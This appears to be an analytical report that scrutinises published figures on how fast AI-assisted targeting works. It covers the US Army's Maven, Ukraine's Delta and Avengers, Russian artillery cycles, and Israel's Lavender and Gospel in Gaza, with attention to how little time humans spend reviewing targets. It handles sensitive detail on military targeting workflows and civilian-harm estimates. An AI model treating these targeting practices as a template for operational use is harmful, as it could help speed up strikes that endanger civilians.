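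Later accounts have repeated the finding without adding evidence. CSIS quotes Probasco and calls the finding the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity. CSET repeated it in 2026, citing only her paper. Army Times wrote that the 20 soldiers had managed "the same workload", which is more specific than Probasco's wording.

O'Callaghan has also given a much smaller ratio. Hvylya's *Palantir's Maven System Plans Iraq-Scale Operations With a Fraction of the Staff*, drawing on The Economist, reports that he said on a podcast that Maven would let a tenth of the usual staff plan a campaign as large as the Iraq War. He added that the system had improved since then. Planning a whole operation is different work from handling urgent targets, so one-tenth and one-hundredth could both be right. A large saving in staff is plausible because so much of the old work was copying data from one system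 to another, but the published evidence is too weak to support a factor of 100.

### Eighty targets an hour

In *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, a February 2024 article in Bloomberg Businessweek, Manson reported one officer's estimate that he could sign off up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. At those rates, he would spend an average of 45 seconds on each target, down from 2 minutes.

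This is rare evidence that human review time itself fell, by more than 60 percent, but it is one man's estimate of his own speed. "Up to 80" sounds like his best hour, while the 30 may be an ordinary one, in which case the comparison exaggerates the change.

Individual reviews could also be much shorter or longer than the 45-second average. The officer might approve 60 obvious targets in 20 seconds each and spend 2 minutes on each of the other 20, which also adds up to an hour. That would be sensible, provided that the obvious targets really were obvious. The calculation also counts only the targets he signed off. If he rejected another 20 in the same hour, he examined 100, and the average drops to 36 seconds.

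Signing off a target may not mean ordering an attack, either. In Maven's workflow, an analyst checks a detection before a decision-maker chooses the target and a commander approves the strike. If the officer was confirming that the algorithm had labeled the object correctly, other people still had to review the target after him. The total human review time would then be longer than 45 seconds, but we can't determine how much longer from his estimate.

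The time he has for judgement also depends on what he stopped doing to save those 75 seconds. He may have spent 90 seconds of the old two minutes opening files in other systems and 30 seconds studying the target. In that case, if Maven puts everything on one screen, he could now study the target for 40 of his 45 seconds. But if he used to study it for 100 seconds, that time has fallen by more than half. Cukor's remark about data gathering makes the first possibility plausible, but the estimate is consistent with both.

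### A thousand an hour and five thousand a day

Army leaders want to go much faster. Probasco says they envision firing units making 1,000 "high-quality decisions" on the battlefield in one hour. One person making all of them without a pause would have 3.6 seconds for each.

Nobody seems to be proposing that one person make all 1,000 decisions in an hour. Probasco writes of firing units in the plural, so many people could share the work. She also defines the decisions as "choosing and dismissing targets", so the goal is not 1,000 attacks an hour. Some dismissals are easy. For example, an officer can rule out a school bus at a glance.

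Even so, the goal would be hard to meet with so small a staff. If a cell of 20 people had to make all 1,000 decisions in an hour, it would have 20 person-hours, or 72 seconds per decision. In that time, staff would have to search the images, confirm the object, check for civilians, match a weapon and ask for approval. At the officer's old pace of 2 minutes per target for his part alone, the cell would need 34 people just to sign off targets.

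Probasco presents the 1,000 an hour as something leaders hope for, but Manson has also given figures for what the system can already handle. She said it could process around 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and 5,000 a day with them, according to GZERO Media (2026). An unnamed official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of the Maven program, gave her matching ratios of a tenfold gain from computer vision and a further fivefold gain from language models, CSIS reports. These figures imply a starting point of about 100 targets a day before computer vision.

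These figures describe throughput, and "process" could mean either that the software has listed an object as a possible target or that staff have taken it all the way to an order. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson explained that the language models speed up the work around the objects in images but do not find the objects themselves. A former technology chief of the program told her that the models can also look for patterns across thousands of detections. Such a gain would put more proposals on an officer's screen without giving the officer more time to read them.

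Each reviewer's workload would depend on the number of reviewers. The table assumes that exactly one person reviews each target, that nobody takes a break, and, for the daily figures, that the work runs evenly around the clock.

| Rate | Time per target with one reviewer | Reviewers needed at 2 minutes each | Reviewers needed at 45 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 an hour | 45 seconds | 3 | 1 |
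| 1,000 a day | 86 seconds | 2 | 1 |
| 5,000 a day | 17 seconds | 7 | 3 |
| 1,000 an hour | 3.6 seconds | 34 | 13 |

The table shows the number of reviewers on duty at any one time. With eight-hour shifts, reviewing 5,000 targets a day at 2 minutes each would take 21 officers in total. A large headquarters can find 21 officers, so a capacity of 5,000 targets a day does not by itself force anyone to hurry. Reviewers would come under pressure if the headquarters kept the old number of them, or used Maven as a reason to cut that number.

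### Whether speed costs rigor

CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality" because people still validate the AI's labels and the software makes this quick and straightforward. CSIS cites no test of this claim, and the requirement that a person validate each label does not establish how carefully they do it.

*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) quotes an officer in Manson's book who described agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in a quick rhythm, "Accept. Accept. Accept." He may be the man who estimated 80 targets an hour. GZERO Media adds that he was an artillery targeter who doubted the system at first but came around to it, and that he could see little of why it had flagged each target.

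His account shows how automation bias might take hold, but it doesn't prove that he was approving bad targets. If analysts had already removed the mistakes, he was right to accept one target after another, and a slower officer would have made the same decisions. To tell whether he was rubber-stamping, we would need to know how many wrong proposals reached him and how many of those he refused.

In tests that Bloomberg reported, Maven's algorithms at the time identified about 60 percent of objects correctly, against 84 percent for the corps' human analysts, and they did worse outside the deserts that dominated their training data. If 40 percent of the labels were still wrong when they reached an officer, he would have to reject 32 of the 80 he reviewed each hour, and a steady run of "accept" would be alarming. But the analysts upstream presumably removed many of the errors, and the models have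 improved since, so the real share of wrong labels could be much lower. The tests also scored the machine and the analysts separately, whereas CSIS's claim is about the two working together under time pressure.

Some evidence suggests that soldiers do not simply trust the system. Operators told Probasco's team that they had noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. They sometimes switched algorithms off when accuracy dropped. In an early trial in Somalia, where more than half of Maven's detections were incorrect, special operators found the software useless and disconnected it, according to Kraus. Users seem to be quite good at noticing when a program is wrong most of the time, but a single mislabeled truck is harder to catch when the program has been right often enough for them to trust it, as the artillery targeter did.

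Software can also improve a review. During a raid by US forces, an algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. The design of the display matters too. Manson told Hendrix that the developers had to decide whether to mark a person on the video with an open box or with a solid blob, which could hide whatever the person was carrying on their shoulder. An officer who can see the person's shoulder clearly might judge better in 45 seconds than one whose view is blocked would in two minutes.

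CSIS is probably right about the time people used to spend collecting data, because searching eight systems faster doesn't reduce the judgement they apply. Its claim remains an assertion for the time spent looking at the target itself. The corps' leaders also do not all describe the human role in the same way. Probasco's "high-quality decisions" suggest someone weighing each target. Cogbill described the human in the loop as an "override if the AI starts to stray", which suggests someone who steps in when something looks wrong. Such supervision takes much less time per target, and it works only if the supervisor can see the error.

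General Chris Donahue, who led the corps as it expanded its early use of Maven to support Ukraine, later said that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated", according to Kraus. Manson told Bateman that an assurance that a human will always make the decision was not enough, and asked whether people had enough time to make one. To answer that, she told Hendrix, the military would have to disclose how long each decision takes and how many sources it uses to check each target. Maven may already hold much of that information. The system tags its data so that people can trace it afterwards. If it also records when an officer opens a proposal and when he accepts it, the Army could measure thousands of actual reviews instead of relying on one man's estimate.

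## Wartime accounts: detection-to-strike times in Ukraine

The times reported from Ukraine come from combat against an enemy who hides, jams radio links and shoots back, so the main objection to the times from Yuma and Fort Irwin doesn't apply to them. But the evidence is less rigorous in other ways, because officers and ministers mostly give the times in interviews or press statements, and neither army publishes the underlying records.

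Most of the Ukrainian figures concern Delta, a digital map on which soldiers mark enemy positions for other units to see. It grew out of Aerorozvidka, a volunteer group that in 2014 was experimenting with reconnaissance drones to guide artillery. *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026), a New York Times article from command posts on the eastern front, reports that the drones' findings had to pass through a chain of radio calls to reach the guns, and by then the target had often gone. The defense ministry took over Delta in 2023, according to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*. In August 2025 the defense minister, Denys Shmyhal, ordered all levels of the armed forces to use it, Janes reported.

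### From a video feed to an attack

James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter pilot who spent six months with the American command that supports Ukraine, described the process for the Modern War Institute at West Point. It starts in Vezha, the part of Delta that shows live drone video. An operator might watch 30 feeds, picked by unit and area. Avengers, a recognition program, searches the connected feeds for vehicles and military equipment. When it finds a probable match, an alert flashes beside the feed.

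A person then looks at the image and classifies the object as specifically as the evidence allows, whether as "howitzer", "car" or just "unknown". The same person publishes the object to the Delta map with its coordinates, the time, the picture and their user name, and nearby units see it immediately. A strike crew can check whether it has the range and payload to attack while an analyst refines the identification and the first drone keeps watching.

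The commander responsible for the area decides whether to attack. In Andreasen's example, that commander has already delegated the authority to act, so nobody has to wait for approval from a distant headquarters. Andreasen contrasts this with the US Army's usual method, in which a report goes up through an intelligence section and a headquarters before an order comes back down.

Méheut and Konovalova watched an attack from the underground command post of the First Separate Assault Regiment. On a live video feed, a frame flashed red around a Russian soldier sprinting along a tree line. A duty officer entered the soldier's coordinates, and a diamond marking the position appeared on the map for every unit in the area. Within minutes, three attack drones were in the air. The first missed, so the officer passed the soldier's position and footage of the failed attempt to two neighboring units,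 whose drone crews could then take over.

Elsewhere in the article, the reporters write about a zone where anything that moves "can be spotted and hit within seconds". That may be true when an armed drone is already overhead. But in the one attack they describe in detail, launching the drones alone took minutes, and the first one didn't hit the man.

### From 72 hours to 2.2 seconds

In October 2025 Shmyhal said that automatic detection identified 70 percent of enemy equipment, in an average of 2.2 seconds, according to UNITED24 Media. This is the most precise figure in these accounts but also the narrowest, because it covers only the time the software takes to detect one item in a video, not the human decision or the use of a weapon.

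A battalion chief of staff in the Khartiia Corps told Méheut and Konovalova that artillery once took at least 20 minutes to fire its first rounds after a unit reported an enemy position, and now takes three to five minutes. Yurii Myronenko, a deputy defense minister and former drone unit commander, described a much larger improvement in *Ukraine's Digital Battle Mgmt Tool Can Spot, Target, Strike In 2 Minutes* (Epstein, 2025). He said that before Delta, the digital battle management tool, detecting a target and relaying the data for a strike could take as much as 72 hours, and that the cycle now takes around two minutes.

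| What someone timed | Source | Old time | New time | Where the clock starts and stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software detecting one vehicle | UNITED24 Media | Not given | 2.2 seconds on average | Within the video analysis |
| Passing on target data | Epstein | As much as 72 hours | About 2 minutes | Detection to relay of the data |
| Artillery, one battalion | Méheut and Konovalova | At least 20 minutes | 3 to 5 minutes | Unit's report to first rounds fired |
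| Fire mission coordinated by hand | Ministry of Defence of Ukraine | 15 to 20 minutes, or longer | Not given | Detection to opening fire |
| 155 mm howitzer | Epstein | Not given | A few minutes, if the crew is ready | Command to firing |
| Small first-person-view drone | Epstein | Not given | As little as 3 minutes | Launch to target |
| Long-range drones and missiles | Epstein | Not given | 30 minutes to several hours | Planning and launch preparation, without flight |

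The new times are all consistent with one another. Suppose a truck drives into a drone's view at 10:00, and Avengers flags it within seconds. The drone crew looks at the image and reports the truck at 10:01. The data reaches a gun battery by 10:02, within the two minutes Myronenko described. The guns open fire between 10:04 and 10:06, three to five minutes after the report, and the shells land about a minute later.

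The old times are harder to reconcile. A battery can't open fire 20 minutes after a sighting if the data takes 72 hours to reach it, so the figures must describe different kinds of target. Twenty minutes is plausible if an observer can radio a battery, and 72 hours if a report passes through several headquarters on paper maps. It is also unclear whether Epstein's 72 hours is an average or a maximum, since he writes that the "average time" might take "as much as" 72 hours.

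A drop from 72 hours to two minutes is a 2,160-fold improvement, while a drop from 20 minutes to between three and five is four- to sevenfold. The second comparison is much more useful because the officer named the weapon and said what starts and ends the interval, and his old time is close to the ministry's. But it is one officer's recollection from one battalion, and he didn't say when "once" was or how often his guns take longer than five minutes.

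These details disappeared within a day. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes* credited the New York Times but presented the artillery time as a drone time. It also started the clock at the detection instead of the unit's report, and stopped it at the strike instead of the first rounds. Myronenko's two-minute figure changed in a similar way. It ends when the data has been relayed, but the full headline of Business Insider's *Ukraine's digital war tool*, the original version of Epstein's article, refers to the time between "finding and striking" targets. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's DELTA AI becomes a digital weapon* put "detecting Russian targets in 2 seconds" in its headline, which a reader could easily take for the army's speed instead of a program's.

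### Guns, small drones and long-range weapons

Better software cannot shorten a shell's flight, which takes 75 seconds at a range of 25 kilometers, according to *Russia's Artillery War in Ukraine*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defense think tank in London. The first shells may also miss. A crew without good data on the weather, the gun and the target's position fires, watches where the rounds land and corrects its aim. The time given by the Khartiia officer runs only to the first rounds, so it leaves out these corrections.

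His three to five minutes probably also depend on the gun being ready to fire. Many guns in Ukraine spend much of their time hidden. *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026), a RUSI study of how Russian attacks have changed since 2022, describes Ukrainian crews who shelter a gun in one place between missions and fire it from another because Russian drones hunt for it. If the crew first has to move the gun out of its shelter, that could easily take longer than all the digital steps combined.

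The times quoted for first-person-view drones are mostly flight time. Myronenko's three minutes run from launch to target, and apply only when the pilot is ready and the wind and terrain allow it. The whole attack takes longer because someone has to find and classify the target before launch. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans cite a pro-Ukrainian source's figure that 43 percent of missions end in a hit. At that rate, a team needs about 2.3 attempts per hit on average (1 ÷ 0.43). If it sends the drones one after another and each flies for three minutes, the flights alone take about seven minutes.

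For weapons that fly hundreds of kilometers, preparation still takes from half an hour to several hours. Myronenko called this cycle longer but "more complex and meticulously planned". The target is often a building or depot that will not move, so there is less to gain from hurrying. Delta's two minutes could also apply to the data for such an attack, but would be a small part of the total time.

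### Thirty seconds with GIS Arta

Before Delta became famous, similar claims circulated about GIS Arta, a Ukrainian program that assigns each target to a suitable weapon within range. Journalists compared it to Uber, which matches passengers with nearby drivers. Daily Kos, an American political blog, wrote that GIS Arta could cut the time "from call to trigger pull" from around 20 minutes to around 30 seconds.

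No published measurement seems to support either number. The old time is probably a rule of thumb for artillery rather than a measurement, because the same round number appears for different armies, guns and years. Isegoria's *No Western artillery system is as capable*, another blog post, states that it typically takes 20 minutes to program coordinates into an artillery piece and fire it. The US Army also gave 20 minutes as its old time at Yuma.

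The dates don't fit a wartime breakthrough either. techsvet.cz's *Říká se mu „dělostřelecký Uber“. Tento systém pomáhá porážet Rusy*, a Czech article based on a report in The Times of London and the developers' own website, says that Ukrainian forces have used GIS Arta since May 2014. A "before" time should therefore come from 2014 or earlier, not from the eve of the 2022 invasion. And if Ukrainian artillery had already reached 30 seconds, the Khartiia officer's three to five minutes would be a large step backward. Thirty seconds is not credible as a typical time for a whole artillery mission, though it may be right for one part of the process, such as choosing a gun and sending it the coordinates, or for a loaded gun that already points the right way.

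Kropyva is a map program that first became popular with artillery units. CSIS reports that a defense ministry survey placed it among the three most used combat systems in the Ukrainian military, and that it shares data with Delta but is not fully integrated with it. A software specialist told the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank in Washington, that Kropyva also works without an internet connection. CSIS gives no times for Kropyva. Since many gunners use both programs, some of the improvement that soldiers credit to Delta may be due to Kropyva, or to having more drones.

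### American target data and satellite images

The United States has also supplied Ukraine with information about targets, partly by using Maven. The Spectator's *Accelerating the ‘kill chain’* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book about Maven, mentions a Russian missile launcher in Ukraine that was destroyed within 18 minutes of being spotted.

If American analysts found the launcher, the 18 minutes include passing its location to another country's army, and people from both countries had to make a decision. They also include the weapon's flight, because the time is measured until the launcher was destroyed. Eighteen minutes is fast for so many steps, but this is one attack, and writers tend to pick memorable ones. The review doesn't include times for other launchers or the number that drove away in time. Its author also doubts that war is getting faster, because drones and AI targeting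 in Ukraine have made movement so dangerous that the front has hardly shifted. That is a fair point about campaigns, but individual attacks could still be taking less time.

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that a project using commercial satellite images had cut the time needed to locate and hit Russian targets by "up to 90%", according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Shortens Kill Chain by 90 Percent Using Direct-to-Soldier Satellite Images*. Vantor, an American satellite company, and three partner firms send images straight to soldiers' phones, tablets and laptops in as little as 15 minutes. Previously the images went through a central review in Kyiv, which could delay them by hours or days.

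The 90 percent figure comes from the companies and from people who took part in the missions. The summary gives only a wide range for the old time, so the new time is uncertain. A 90 percent cut would reduce two and a half hours to 15 minutes, but two days to almost five hours. The 15 minutes for delivering an image does not cover the whole attack, because soldiers still have to study the image and fly a drone to the target.

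In this case, unlike the others, the project saved time by removing a human check. Some of the delay in Kyiv was surely spent waiting for approval. But reviewers presumably also checked the information, and former intelligence officials warned that soldiers are more likely to act on incorrect information without such intermediaries.

How much that matters depends on the target. In one mission, a Ukrainian brigade compared old and new images of a former agricultural site, saw fresh tracks that fitted military vehicles, concluded that the Russians were storing ammunition there and attacked it with drones. The brigade may well have been right, but a working farm also has heavy vehicles and fresh tracks. This judgement is much harder than recognizing a tank, so a check by a second person would be more useful.

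### Russian times

Field research gives better evidence about Russian detection-to-strike times than about Ukrainian ones. RUSI's researchers have interviewed Ukrainian soldiers since 2022, but they leave out most of what they learn about Ukrainian tactics because publishing it would help Russia.

*Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Zabrodskyi, 2022) draws on operational data from the Ukrainian General Staff. According to The Economist's summary, Russian units with their own drones struck targets three to five minutes after detecting them. Units that relied on a higher headquarters for drones took around half an hour and were less accurate.

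In *Meatgrinder*, Watling and Reynolds (2023) found much the same a year later, after interviewing members of ten Ukrainian brigades. When a Russian Orlan-10 drone found a target, artillery engaged it in around three to five minutes. When the Russians had only picked up a radio signal, it took 20 to 30 minutes, probably because a signal gives a rougher location that someone needs to confirm. 19FortyFive, a defense news site, reports the researchers' average for Russian fire against Ukrainian guns as 30 minutes, except when drones helped. RUSI's commentary on artillery puts the best cycles at three minutes and others at 30.

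These figures have limits. Watling and Reynolds call their work reportage, not academic analysis, and they cite a single interview for the times of three to five minutes and 20 to 30 minutes. Ukrainian soldiers also know when shells land on them but usually have to guess when a drone crew first saw them, because the crew might have watched a trench for an hour before anyone in it heard the engine.

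Accounts also varied widely. In those from 2022 that Kaushal and Cranny-Evans collected, Russian shells hit one Ukrainian battery while it was still setting up, but other soldiers remembered a lag of close to three hours. A Russian rocket-launcher commander with the call sign "Kozyr" told Russian media in May 2025 that his crew usually takes up to seven minutes to get into position and fire at coordinates from a drone, according to www1.ru. The article presents this as a reduction but gives no earlier time.

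The Russian figures give reason to doubt that new software explains most of the speed. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans note that Russian units were already attacking within minutes of finding a target in eastern Ukraine in 2014 and 2015. In 2022, few units had Strelets, the Russian system for sending target data from scouts to guns, and some of those that did left it in their baggage. Units with their own drones still managed three to five minutes, the same time the Khartiia officer reported for his guns in 2026. The fast units on both sides have a drone that watches the target live, a short chain of communication to the guns and a commander nearby who can order fire. Software can extend this arrangement to many more units and let one unit's drone serve another's guns, which would increase the number of five-minute attacks but not shorten the fastest time.

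Russian long-range strikes were slow for organizational reasons. Early in the war, target data went to Moscow and then to the military districts, which worked it into a 24-hour strike plan. Russia has since launched far larger waves of missiles and drones, but they typically come four to eight days apart. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans conclude that Russian planners haven't necessarily become quicker and that each plan now covers a longer attack.

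### Who reports the times

The Ukrainian defense ministry develops Delta and benefits when allies admire it. According to CEPA, officials said in 2025 that at least one NATO country had looked into adopting the system. A drop from 72 hours to two minutes makes Delta look good, so the ministry has an incentive to overstate both the earlier delay and the current speed.

Ukraine's 8th Corps has promoted its own targeting service, Target Hub, in similar terms. According to Euromaidan Press' *8th Corps pioneers “Uber” for strikes*, the corps boasts that Russians once had three days to flee and now have "minutes to pray". The three days match Myronenko's 72 hours. The corps may have found the same delay independently, but it is at least as likely that both were repeating a figure people in the Ukrainian military often quote.

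A research director at BAE Systems, a British arms company, told Janes that data takes minutes to travel from a sensor through a command post to a gun. The director said the company's new fire control system should cut this to seconds, but that figure is a goal for the product, and suppliers have a reason to call existing methods slow.

People who write about speed in war can also have a business interest in it. Oleksiy Honcharuk, a former Ukrainian prime minister, chairs the board of a drone company and leads the supervisory board of Aerorozvidka, and he is open about these roles. In *Time Domain*, Honcharuk (2026) argues that armies now compete for time as much as for territory. By speed he mostly means how many weeks a unit needs to change its tactics and equipment, so his argument does not support claims about how many minutes each target takes.

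People with a stake in the result can still give accurate figures, and some of these people also said things that don't help their case. Myronenko volunteered that long-range weapons can take hours and that tired crews are slower. Andreasen wants the US Army to license Delta immediately, but he reports that automatic tracking on attack drones works less well than many presentations suggest.

The best support for three to five minutes is that a Ukrainian officer gives that time for his own guns and Ukrainian soldiers give it for the Russian guns that shell them. The soldiers have little reason to make Russian artillery look good, although an army asking its allies for weapons has some reason to stress the threat. Three to five minutes is therefore a believable time for artillery with a drone overhead and a gun ready to fire. The figures of 72 hours, 30 seconds and 90 percent have no comparable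 support.

### How long anyone looks

In the Ukrainian process, a person usually classifies the object and orders the attack. No ministry, unit or researcher seems to have published how long either step takes. The ministry promises that a human makes the final decision, and Andreasen describes the person who reviews an alert, but neither gives a time.

The reported times set some limits on how long people could have spent on decisions. If a Russian attack takes three minutes in total and the shell flies for 75 seconds, 105 seconds remain for passing on the target, deciding to fire and aiming the gun, so nobody can have spent two minutes examining the target after timing began. For the Khartiia battalion, the order to fire and the gun's preparation must both fit into the three to five minutes after the report. The target was probably classified before the report, so those minutes don't limit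 how long classification took.

Sometimes there is no separate order to fire that could be timed. Watling and Reynolds describe a Russian arrangement in which a drone's information goes to the command post and, at the same time, to an observer who passes it directly to the mortars. The commander can watch and step in, but the attack can go ahead without him. The local commander in Andreasen's account made part of the decision in advance by delegating his authority before the vehicle appeared. In both cases, whoever looked at the video makes the judgement about the particular target.

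How hard that judgement is depends partly on how often Avengers flags the wrong object. The 70 percent figure measures only the share of enemy equipment that the program finds. Suppose 1,000 enemy vehicles appear on video and Avengers finds 700. If it also flags 7 wrecks and civilian cars, about 1 percent of its alerts are false, and a quick glance at each may be enough. If it flags 300, 30 percent are false, and a reviewer who accepts every alert would put 300 wrong objects on the map. CSIS writes that Avengers can distinguish decoys from real targets but gives no error rate.

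Strike counts don't show that reviews are hurried, either. RBC-Ukraine reported Shmyhal as saying that the military verified more than 130,000 destroyed or damaged targets in the two months after his order, or a little over 2,000 a day. If 200 command posts shared them equally, each would handle about 11 a day. Even if there were many more sightings than strikes, an officer could spend several minutes on each sighting. The pressure to decide fast comes less from the number of targets than from their movement, since a target may reach the next trees in 30 seconds.

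The weapon also affects how long people can keep checking the target. An ordinary shell can't be called back once it is fired. The pilot of a first-person-view drone sees the target through the camera during the approach and can turn away, so the three minutes of flight can also be used for review. Andreasen found that experienced pilots often prefer to steer the last stretch by hand, partly because they notice when automatic tracking has locked on to the wrong thing. When jamming cuts the video, the tracking has to finish the attack alone, and the pilot can no longer check the target.

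The Lancet, a Russian drone that can circle for about 40 minutes before it dives, can give its operators even more time to notice a mistake. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans write that a second drone typically watches the target until the Lancet arrives. Such an attack could take ten times as long as one with a howitzer.

Ukraine, like the US Army with Maven, may already hold the records needed to measure how long people take to make decisions. Delta stores when each object appeared and who reported it, and CSIS says that the system never deletes data. If Vezha also logs its alerts, the ministry could check whether quick classifications were wrong more often than slow ones. Andreasen proposes something similar for American exercises, which he thinks should measure the time from detection to a "correct engagement decision". Approving the wrong truck in ten seconds would count as a poor result on that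 measure, although it would improve every average that armies have published so far.

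## Interviews: how long Israeli officers say they reviewed targets in Gaza

Nobody has published a human review time for Ukraine, but there is one for Gaza. A senior Israeli intelligence officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each suspect before approving him as a target for bombing. Abraham reported this in *Lavender*, an April 2024 article for +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its Hebrew sister site, Local Call. The officer, whom the article calls B., was one of six intelligence officers Abraham interviewed who had worked with AI targeting after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023.

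### What the three programs produce

Lavender uses surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to rate almost everyone there from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Its developers trained it on data about known members, and it looks for people who resemble them, for example by often changing phones. It lists people as suspected militants if their rating is above a threshold the army chooses. B. said the list held 37,000 people at its peak.

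The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, identifies buildings and other sites, such as tunnels and rocket launchers, as targets. Tal Mimran, who advised the Israeli government on targeting in earlier operations, says in OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) that other programs collect and sort the intelligence before the Gospel recommends a target to a human analyst.

"Where's Daddy?" tracks people who are already on a list and alerts an officer when one of them enters his family's home. Israeli intelligence veterans interviewed in 2024 for *Kill Lists*, in the London Review of Books, confirmed that the army had used all three programs widely in Gaza.

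### What B. checked in 20 seconds

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and concluded that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. According to Abraham, the army then let officers adopt the program's lists without examining the evidence behind each name.

For low-ranking suspects, the only remaining check was whether the person was a man. The armed groups have no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. B. apparently checked by listening to the suspect's voice. "I would invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage," he said, and he did dozens a day. He thought he added only "a stamp of approval".

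His 20 seconds therefore covers checking one fact about one kind of suspect. It leaves out the estimate of civilian deaths that was still required before a strike, the choice of a bomb, and the wait for the man to come home. Someone else may have spent longer on the civilian estimate, but Abraham's sources said that software did most of the estimating too. The program took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighborhood that had supposedly fled. To save time, nobody watched the house to see who was still there.

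It is unclear how long the army worked this way. One of the six officers, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two. Abraham later said in a late 2025 +972 Magazine podcast, *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, that checking that the target was a man was the only supervision for "many, many months", apart from the civilian estimate. E.'s version is hard to reconcile with the rest of the article. If the army approved the lists after two weeks, the bombing he described would have been ending just as the short check began. Another source said that the tracking programs did not take in everyone marked by Lavender until a few weeks later, when Israeli brigades entered Gaza. The practice probably lasted for at least weeks.

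### Seven hours from alert to bomb

An attack could come hours after a 20-second review. One officer told Abraham that his team learned at 8 p.m. that a target was at home, and that the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m. By then the man had moved elsewhere with his family, and two other families with children were in the building.

Twenty seconds is less than a thousandth of those seven hours. Someone had plenty of time to check again whether the man was still inside, but nobody did. The sources said officers sometimes confirmed the location a second time and sometimes assumed that a man who had been home in the last few hours was still there. B. described a similar delay between his unit marking houses and the air force bombing them all at 5 a.m.

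Other attacks may have been much faster. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) describes a bomb that hit an apartment block in northern Gaza in May 2024, less than three minutes after two young men entered. It killed both men and five members of a family who lived there. The newspaper assumes that AI was involved but gives no evidence, and the account of the men entering comes from a neighbor. The army might also have been following the two men for hours, so a long review could have taken place before they entered.

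According to *Algorithmic targeting* (2025), a study by the Belgian peace research group GRIP, an Israeli military modernization program called Momentum aimed to destroy targets "within seconds" of a sensor identifying them. For people on Lavender's list, such an interval would start when the suspect came home, so it would not include the earlier check of who he was.

### 206 hours of work

At 20 seconds each, reviewing 37,000 people would take about 206 hours, so ten officers working ten hours a day could finish in just over two days. The table compares this with longer reviews. Its 3-minute and 5-hour figures are the shortest and longest times that Dwoskin (2024) reported for vetting a recommendation from Lavender or the Gospel early in the war, in a center with about 300 soldiers. Dwoskin's article, *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, is a Washington Post investigation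 that the NZ Herald republished.

| Review time per person | Total work for 37,000 people | Ten officers, ten hours a day | 300 officers, ten hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 2 days | Under an hour |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 hours | 19 days | About 6 hours |
| 1 hour | 37,000 hours | About a year | 12 days |
| 5 hours | 185,000 hours | About 5 years | 62 days |

These calculations use a list of people, not a list of strikes, and no source says that officers reviewed everyone on it. An Israeli army database from May 2025 indicated that the army believed it had killed about 8,900 militants, according to a summary on +972 Magazine's *Investigations* page. Officers may not have checked some names individually. One officer told Abraham that he once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system in a day, on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had dropped. Checking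 each person for 20 seconds would have taken him almost seven hours.

The table also suggests that reviewers had time to spend more than 20 seconds on each name. Three hundred people dividing the names among them could have spent an hour on each and finished in less than two weeks, although not all of them were reviewers and they had other work. If B.'s "dozens" means 60 men a day, his checks took 20 minutes of the day. He could have spent five minutes on each man and finished in five hours.

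The reviews seem to have been short because the army required little checking. A source who defended the practice said that verifying a senior commander was worth an officer's time, but that for a junior militant "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it". He accepted that some attacks would hit the wrong people. B. also said that superiors shouted at his unit to bring more targets.

### Errors that a voice cannot reveal

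Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people and 100 of them are not militants. If 10 of those 100 are women and the officer removes all 10, 990 people remain, of whom 90 are wrongly marked. The error rate falls from 10 percent to 9.1 percent. Listening to each voice for an hour would give the same result, because checking for a male voice does not distinguish civilian men from militants.

B. said that most of the mistakes happened when a Hamas member gave his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man. The check would have caught the error only if he had given it to a woman. To catch the other errors, an officer would have had to look at why the rating was high and who was now using the phone. Automation bias was hardly a factor, since officers were required to accept the program's output and had almost no means of questioning it.

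The 10 percent error rate may also be too low. If the sample contained 300 people, chance alone means the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 87 to 93 percent. More importantly, the army changed the threshold. B. said that on days without enough targets, it attacked people with lower ratings. When it defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the list included police officers and civil defense workers. People with lower ratings are presumably more likely to be civilians, so the sample's error rate doesn't carry over to a longer list. If the rate were 10 percent for all 37,000 people marked, 3,700 of them would have been marked wrongly.

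The army was also unlikely to discover that the error rate had changed. According to Abraham, it stopped checking whether strikes on junior suspects had killed the intended person. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

### A hundred targets a day

The best-known figure for the Gospel is the number of targets it generated per day. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until early 2023, told the news site Ynet that the system generated 100 targets a day, while the army had at times created 50 a year in Gaza. He was describing an 11-day operation in May 2021, not the war that began in 2023. *A mass assassination factory*, a November 2023 investigation by +972 Magazine, quotes the interview.

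One hundred targets a day is 730 times the rate of 50 a year, but 50 a year can't have been normal for all kinds of target. Israel struck at least 5,266 targets in Gaza during the 2014 war, which would have taken more than a century to prepare at that rate. Kochavi may have been thinking of an unusually slow year, or of a type of target that takes a lot of work.

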